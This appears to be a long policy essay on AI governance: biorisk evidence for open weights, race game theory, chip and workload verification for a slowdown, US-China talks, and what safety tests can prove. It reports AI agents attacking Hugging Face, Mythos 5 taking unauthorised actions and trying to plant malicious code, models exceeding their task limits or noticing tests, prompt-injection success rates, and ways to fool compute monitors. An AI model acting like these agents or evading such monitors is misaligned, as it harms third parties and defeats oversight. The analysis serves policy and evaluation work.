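The argument that defenders need open weights is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, partly because fewer defenders need a powerful model. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, but relatively few laboratories design vaccines or track outbreaks, and a developer could vet many of them for access. Publishing the weights would still help researchers whom no company had approved, particularly in poorer countries.

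Much therefore depends on how much a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. The best evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

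The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
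| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. People with AI still got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

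The result is reassuring about complete beginners, but it has important limits. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

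The trial tested closed models without the extra filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions. It is still relevant to open models because they have since caught up. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores higher on Epoch AI's general index than OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which participants could use. Today's models may help more than those did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

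AI seems to help more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of digital biology tasks in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The same review suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Biosecurity experts worry more about that group than about undergraduates, and Hong's trial provides little evidence about it.

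Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological abilities in AI agents, recommends stronger screening. It also recommends that developers suppress models' ability to evade screening, and suggests tiered access to other laboratory skills that could be misused.

### Deciding which models to release

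The November framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is an attempt to base release decisions on such evidence. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers first try to remove a model's safeguards and train it for misuse, then evaluate the altered version. They also want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones.

A model then falls into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if altered versions would also be acceptable. In the yellow zone, it should release in stages or give access only to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. The limits depend partly on how well society could withstand the harm, so better hospital security could make a given model safe enough to publish.

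This is a sensible way to account for defence, but published weights become available in every country at once. A model that well-protected American banks can cope with may be too dangerous for hospitals elsewhere, and the framework doesn't specify whose readiness should determine whether the weights are published.

Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which saves small developers trouble. But if closed models improve quickly during 2027, a model as capable as GLM-5.3 could soon count as well below the frontier even though it would be no less dangerous. The red zone would cover such a model only if its limits stayed fixed.

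The framework leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. People who fear an AI takeover would probably object, since nobody could shut down every copy of a published model. The framework is also voluntary, and one of its two sponsors is known for publishing powerful models. Even so, following the framework would require most open developers to do more than they do now.

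### What would change people's minds

Supporters of open weights should reconsider if investigators repeatedly found that criminals with little skill had carried out serious attacks they could not have managed without an open model. A single case would mean less, because attackers can often choose between several tools. It would also count heavily against the supporters' position if attacks kept coming sooner after fixes are released and losses rose at organisations that update at a normal speed. In biology, the most important finding would come from a larger version of Hong's trial, if people with some training succeeded several times as often when using current open models with their safeguards removed.

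Supporters of limits should reconsider if losses from hacking fell after strong open models were released, particularly at small organisations that used those models for defence. They would also have less reason to keep weights private if criminals got the same help from closed models despite the monitoring. For biology, they would need to see filtering that still worked after outside experts had spent months trying to restore the missing knowledge, with internet access allowed. Their case would weaken further if a trial large enough to detect a modest benefit found none, even for trained biologists.

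## Can one company or country slow down without losing its lead?

The gap between open and closed models also affects how much a leading developer can slow down. A developer that is six months ahead can give up part of its lead and stay in front, but a two-week lead leaves little room for this. Axios used the term "prisoner's dilemma" to describe the position of the leading companies, where many people say that AI may need to slow down but that no company can risk doing it alone.

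### Why both sides race

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, each choose whether to race or slow down. Alpha's score comes first in each cell, and a higher score means a better outcome for that company.

| | Beta slows down | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alpha races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Alpha does better by racing, whatever Beta does. If Beta slows down, Alpha gets 4 points by racing instead of 3, and if Beta races, Alpha gets 2 instead of 1. Beta is in the same position, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

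Penalties can change this. Racing always gains a company one point, so slowing down becomes the better choice once the expected penalty is more than one point. If inspectors catch eight cheats in ten, a penalty of 1.3 points is enough. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 10 points, which is far more than winning the race is worth. Good checks also help without a penalty, because if Alpha notices within a week that Beta has sped up, Alpha can speed up too, and Beta gains only a week.

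The choice also changes if the companies think racing endangers them. Suppose both believe that if either one races, the risk of disaster lowers each company's payoff by 2 points. Racing against a slow competitor is then worth only 2 points, while slowing down together is still worth 3. But if Beta races, Alpha gets −1 by slowing down and 0 by racing. Alpha's best choice is therefore to do whatever Beta does, and with these numbers it should slow down if it thinks Beta is more likely than not to do the same. So even companies that fear a race need some way to check on each other. If a second racer made disaster much more likely, Alpha should slow down even if Beta doesn't, which is one way to defend Häggström's demand that Anthropic stop regardless of its competitors.

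Public statements don't show how a company sees the choice. Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause is consistent with fearing the race, but a company that planned to cheat during one could say the same thing.

### How long a lead lasts

If a leader is six months ahead and works at half speed for a year, it makes six months' worth of its normal progress. A follower at full speed makes twelve months' worth, so the lead disappears. But if the follower can no longer learn from the leader's outputs and this slows it to three-quarters speed, it makes only nine months' worth, and the leader stays three months ahead.

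| Follower's speed | Lead after one year | When the lead runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | After 12 months |
| Three-quarters | 3 months | After 24 months |
| Half | 6 months | Never |

Small changes in the follower's speed therefore greatly change how long the leader can go slowly without losing its lead. This is why people who want to slow down care about distillation. It isn't clear how much Chinese developers rely on it, but if stopping it slowed them by a quarter, an American leader's lead would last twice as long. Restricting chips could also slow the follower, while a leader that published its weights would give up its whole lead at once.

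Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate for an American pause is in effect the same calculation, but it assumes that the leader stops completely. American companies have shorter leads over each other. A company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor would lose its lead after four months at half speed.

The calculation assumes the follower keeps its speed as it catches up. This probably exaggerates the danger, because a developer that depends on copying has less to copy as it gets closer. But the calculation may understate the harm of losing the lead. If AI speeds up AI research, whoever is ahead at the end of the slowdown could extend its lead quickly.

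### Finding the chips

A slowdown across several countries needs inspectors, and most proposals would start with inspecting AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals. They think governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

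Chips that companies have already installed are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably find many more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

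Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A smaller one may look like any other building. How much this matters depends on how much computation an agreement allows. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about three days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, and more than nine months to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law.

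Satellites could therefore help considerably in verifying a slowdown among frontier developers, but much less in enforcing MIRI's halt. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centres. If governments tracked all new chips, the hidden ones would gradually wear out, though better algorithms would let those that remained do more.

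### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the owner is using them for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that electricity use isn't enough to show this, because training a model can look much like simulating the climate. More precise measurements may work better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to readings from permitted work, such as running a finished model, and tested whether it could detect other work.

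The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in several ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, these results come from one chip and a small model, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector. At the same false alarm rate, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

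The detector also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If inspectors left some of that work out, the detector usually raised constant alarms, which would alert them to the problem. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it, with no sign to inspectors that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips closely while making the recording.

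Other methods cover a whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, using equipment that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still have to compare the recordings with what the operator said it was doing.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies report twice a year how much computing each customer used. They would multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. This would be cheap because cloud companies already keep billing records. However, it relies on the companies' own figures, and a report every six months could arrive long after a 60-day waiting period had ended.

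MIRI's draft agreement would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, at least at first. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly adds round-the-clock surveillance to its inspections of nuclear sites. They also propose limiting how fast chips can exchange data, because training a large model requires faster connections than running a finished one. An inspector who can walk around a data centre may learn commercial or military secrets, so governments might resist the most reliable checks.

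None of these methods fits Amodei's speed limit well. Most try to distinguish training a model from running one, but agents that do AI research are already trained and are just being run. A company could use a new model to design its successor while most of its chips appeared to be doing permitted work. To detect this, someone would have to read the company's records and ask its engineers which model had written the code, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the "key step" in verifying any promise to slow down. Evaluators can work only where a company admits them, and a deal with China would need people with similar access inside Moonshot and Alibaba.

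Scher and Thiergart add that it may be very difficult to design checks that still work against a cheater with highly capable AI. If they are right, a slowdown that governments agree on soon will be easier to verify than one they agree on later.

### Do chip controls help or hurt a deal with China?

Supporters of chip controls want to keep China far enough behind that the United States can be careful without losing its lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in December, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but a narrower one in models. On this view, loosening the controls would give away the larger advantage. A longer lead might also help in negotiations, because China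 would gain more from an agreement that held the United States back if it didn't expect to overtake the United States otherwise.

Opponents think the controls make an agreement less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to a belief that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins, which leaves little room for both countries to gain. Chinese officials who think Washington wants to keep China permanently behind have good reason to see a proposed slowdown as part of the same plan, and would be reluctant to admit American inspectors.

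The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to American chips on November 16, the day Donald Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries now have to identify their users, and exporters need extra licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Analysts told CNA that such restrictions were testing a fragile improvement in relations between the two countries (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The summit was friendly but left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

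The controls may also weaken verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to count its chips by monitoring TSMC and ASML and will need Beijing's cooperation.

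Chip controls therefore probably help the United States if it slows down alone or with its allies, but they make a deal with China somewhat harder. The balance depends largely on whether China would sign a serious agreement in the next few years if the controls were lifted, and there is little evidence either way. The requirement to identify users is an exception, because the records it produces would also help to verify an agreement.

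### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk, but not to slow down. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026, in *Before the first AI crisis*) noted that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement.

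In November Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two sides share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

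Even a basic hotline could be useful. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected the American government, and a quick call could have calmed them. But Washington can't warn anyone about an incident that a company hasn't reported, so the hotline will depend partly on US incident reporting laws.

Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at the November summit in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the promise covered "any military decisions" and later that it covered major operations, a much narrower commitment. Neither version limits the development of models.

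Chinese officials have sounded more willing than American ones to coordinate. After the September visit, the Chinese government called dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi gave up little by saying this, because he did not offer to slow Chinese developers or open their data centres to inspectors. The Chinese company Z.ai co-sponsored November's guide on releasing open models, but the guide doesn't cover the pace of development.

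Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The compact's disclosure and independent checks would make a later slowdown easier to verify, though the compact itself isn't a plan to slow down. The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because both the United States and China are members. But Trump opposes global rules, so he may accept only a text limited to general principles.

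### When competitors may agree to slow down

Even within the United States, companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law, and good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for companies to pause when a model fails a safety test. Each company could choose to pause under public pressure. The companies could agree among themselves to pause, which carries the greatest antitrust risk. They could each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would tell them all to pause if any company's model failed. Or the law could require them to pause.

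Using an auditor would avoid some of the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to negotiate or share plans with each other, but a court might still treat matching contracts as an agreement between competitors. A law would be safer, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal. A company that admits evaluators or adopts a waiting period on its own, as Anthropic has done, avoids these problems.

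### What would show that a slowdown can hold

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small test of whether a company will keep its promise under competition. It would be encouraging if METR confirmed that Anthropic kept to the wait even in a month when a competitor released a better model. It would be more encouraging if several companies adopted the 60-day wait, evaluators caught one of them breaking it, and that company then faced a real penalty.

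A longer slowdown would also show how much followers depend on the leaders. If the leading companies worked at half speed for six months, a follower working at full speed should gain three months on them. If estimates such as those from AISI and Epoch AI showed a gain of only one month, slowing down would reduce the lead less than many people fear. If followers gained the full three months, the leaders could not keep up the slowdown for long unless the followers slowed down too.

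Even before a treaty exists, governments could test whether they can find hidden chips. One agency could hide 1,000 chips in an ordinary building, and another could try to find them using electricity records, satellite images and tips. Repeated failures to find them would be a strong reason not to rely on an agreement with a low limit on training, but would matter less for an agreement that covered only the largest training runs.

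China's willingness will be harder to judge. A named office at each end of the incident channel would be a useful early sign, as would a prompt warning about a real accident, especially an embarrassing one. Letting each country's experts monitor one working data centre in the other country for several months would provide much better evidence. If either side refused even that, a company or country that slowed down would be relying mostly on its own lead.

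## How much can tests show about a model's safety?

Release rules and waiting periods both depend on judging how dangerous a model is, usually by testing it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what the testers measured and which claims the result supports. A developer might want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards hold, or that it behaves well when nobody is watching. These claims need different evidence, and each is harder to establish than the one before.

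### Ability, safeguards and unobserved behaviour

To find out whether a model can help design a virus, testers can switch off its refusals, give it good tools and compare its work with an expert's. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers managing to bring it out.

This doubt matters more as models improve. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

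Safeguards are harder to test. No wording can extract instructions for making a virus from a model that doesn't know them, but if the model knows and refuses to help, testers have to show that nobody can get round the refusal, including attackers with more time and newer methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, which tested whether malicious instructions hidden in outside material could misdirect the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the test used a fixed collection of 1,810 attacks, and real attackers will invent others.

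Testers can imitate an attacker, but they can't observe how a model behaves when it is unobserved, so they have to infer this from its behaviour in tests. Recent models often detect signs that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### What 1,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At any higher failure rate, seeing no failures would be even less likely, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. A shortcut for estimating this bound, called the "rule of three", is to divide three by the number of trials.

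If people use the model a million times a day, a 0.3% failure rate means about 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Tests are therefore much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that fails once in 100 trials has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. Testers need almost 30,000 trials to be equally confident of catching a model that fails once in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100 questions.

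David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", according to Zhang. He is right about rare catastrophes, but the claim is too strong for everyday failures, where passing a test can be good evidence of safety.

The calculation assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many versions of the same question, and a model that handles one well will probably handle the others well too. In one of Kaur's examples, with families of 25 loosely related questions, 1,000 trials provide roughly as much information as 294 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to about 1%.

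Above all, the trials have to resemble real use. If all 1,000 questions are in English and the model fails only in Welsh, finding no failures puts no limit on the failure rate for Welsh speakers, and asking more English questions won't help. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test questions were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and the test sets may resemble criminals' requests more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

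The format of a test can also affect the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether a model picks from a list of answers or writes its own.

One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on a representative sample of past conversations to predict how it will behave after release. OpenAI did something similar with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks before it released Astra. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that customers may use the model differently from its staff. Past conversations also can't include uses that only a more capable model makes possible.

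### What testing has found and missed

Tests have changed what companies and governments do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

Government tests have also given early warning about hacking. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, The Decoder reports. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

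Tests have a weaker record of predicting misbehaviour. In a July 9 assessment listed in *Scheming research*, its collection of findings on each model, Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) than the comparison models. Later that month OpenAI admitted that agents running on Sol and a stronger model had attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't strictly contradict Apollo's finding, which was only a comparison, and OpenAI had made the agents less likely to refuse. But anyone who took the finding as general reassurance would have been misled.

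Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. In September, Anthropic raised its rating to low for Fable 5.1 because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations were meant to measure hacking ability, so the company learned about alignment partly by accident.

The UK institute had a similar experience in late July, when it ran seven models through 122 attempts at simulated attacks. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and one of its agents tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a person rejected the code and that investigators found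 no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the companies' safeguards, so the results don't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

Evaluators often acknowledge the limits of their own tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't prove Astra would respect every boundary in real use. The caution was justified. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK institute found Astra still went beyond its task in a minority of cases, even when the limits were explicit.

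Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by Ivanov attributes this partly to the model's awareness that it was being tested. A refusal like this is more useful to a regulator than a clean result that the evaluator doesn't trust.

Readers of system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards, often can't check the statistics. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful responses and trials. None gave enough information to work out how independent the trials were.

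### When the weights are public

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can alter the model and use versions the developer never tested. The original test results are most reliable for ability, because an altered copy usually starts with the same knowledge, though further training or better tools can add to it. Tests of refusals lose most of their value once someone removes the refusals. Findings about how the model behaves when unobserved apply only to unaltered copies, since even harmless fine-tuning can change how a model acts.

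Developers can test altered versions of a model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But they can try only the methods they know about and have only weeks to do it, while users can keep experimenting for years.

Publishing a model also makes its failures harder to count. The developer of a closed model that fails 3,000 times a day might notice a pattern and fix the problem, but nobody sees all the uses of a downloaded model. On the other hand, outsiders can repeat the developer's tests, which should expose careless or misleading results sooner.

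### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. That freedom is reasonable for a company trying to improve its product, but a company could also use it to avoid an awkward test.

A tester can depend on an AI company without being paid by it. METR took no fee for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but it says AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies provide access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that several testers may have to share one connection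 with strict limits on use.

Good tests are also expensive. A developer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, says that buying information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Anthropic's idea of a common industry fund would help with such costs, but evaluators would still need permission to use the models.

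Government evaluators also depend on developers for access where testing is voluntary. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. This may have been an isolated case, since OpenAI did let the institute test Astra, but it shows that public funding alone doesn't guarantee access.

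Companies also influence what evaluators can publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that evaluators of one Anthropic model could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their findings. For its spring report on four developers, METR let each company decide which of its own non-public evidence could appear, but gave none of them editorial control. METR could therefore state its own conclusions, but the companies could withhold evidence that readers would need to check those conclusions.

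### Why the same limits lead to opposite conclusions

How much evidence someone should demand depends on how dangerous they think a model is before testing and how bad a mistake would be. Kaur puts this into a formula:

required reduction in the odds of danger = starting odds × (cost of releasing a dangerous model ÷ cost of a needless delay)

Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is dangerous and thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Test results would have to lower the odds of danger a hundredfold to justify release. A regulator who weighs the two mistakes the same way but starts with odds of 1 to 100 would need no test. Someone who thinks a mistake could kill everyone would need far more evidence than current tests provide.

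People who want better tests can point out that a skilled attempt to make a model misbehave gives far more evidence about its safety than a single question from a standard list. In Kaur's example, a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, and three independent failures cut them more than 700-fold. But the team has to know its success rates, and it can measure them only on models already known to be dangerous or safe. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need deeper access to models, because tests based only on a model's answers are becoming less informative about deception.

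Supporters of slower development conclude that evaluators need more time. A 60-day wait would allow several independent attempts, while a few days might allow only one. However, more time alone doesn't make a test resemble real use, so a slowdown would help most if companies used it to develop better tests.

People who want a ban doubt that any test would be enough. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group, argues that even trustworthy warnings matter only if someone is required to act on them. That argument supports a government veto as much as a ban. The stronger argument for a ban is that testing a superintelligence would require building one first. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, takes a milder position. He wants outsiders to start testing during training because a misaligned model could do harm before release.

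People who emphasise resilience expect some failures to get past every test, so they would rather prepare hospitals, banks and software makers to survive them. Preparation also helps against dangers that no tester thought of, but not when the first failure would be irreversible.

### What would settle the matter

A government could measure evaluators' skill by giving them some ordinary models and some with deliberately hidden faults, without telling them which were which. If several teams found nearly all the faults and raised few false alarms, regulators could put much more trust in a clean result. If the teams missed many faults, passing a test shouldn't be enough for release.

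Developers could also publish predicted failure rates before each release, and auditors could compare them with the actual rates afterwards. Accurate predictions over several generations of models would strengthen the case for relying on tests, while repeated serious accidents that nobody predicted would strengthen the case for slowing down. For open models, auditors would have to rely on samples from companies willing to share their records.

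Neither exercise could settle the dispute about superintelligence. Even if evaluators became very good at finding faults in today's models, people would still disagree about whether the same methods would work on a system more capable than its testers.
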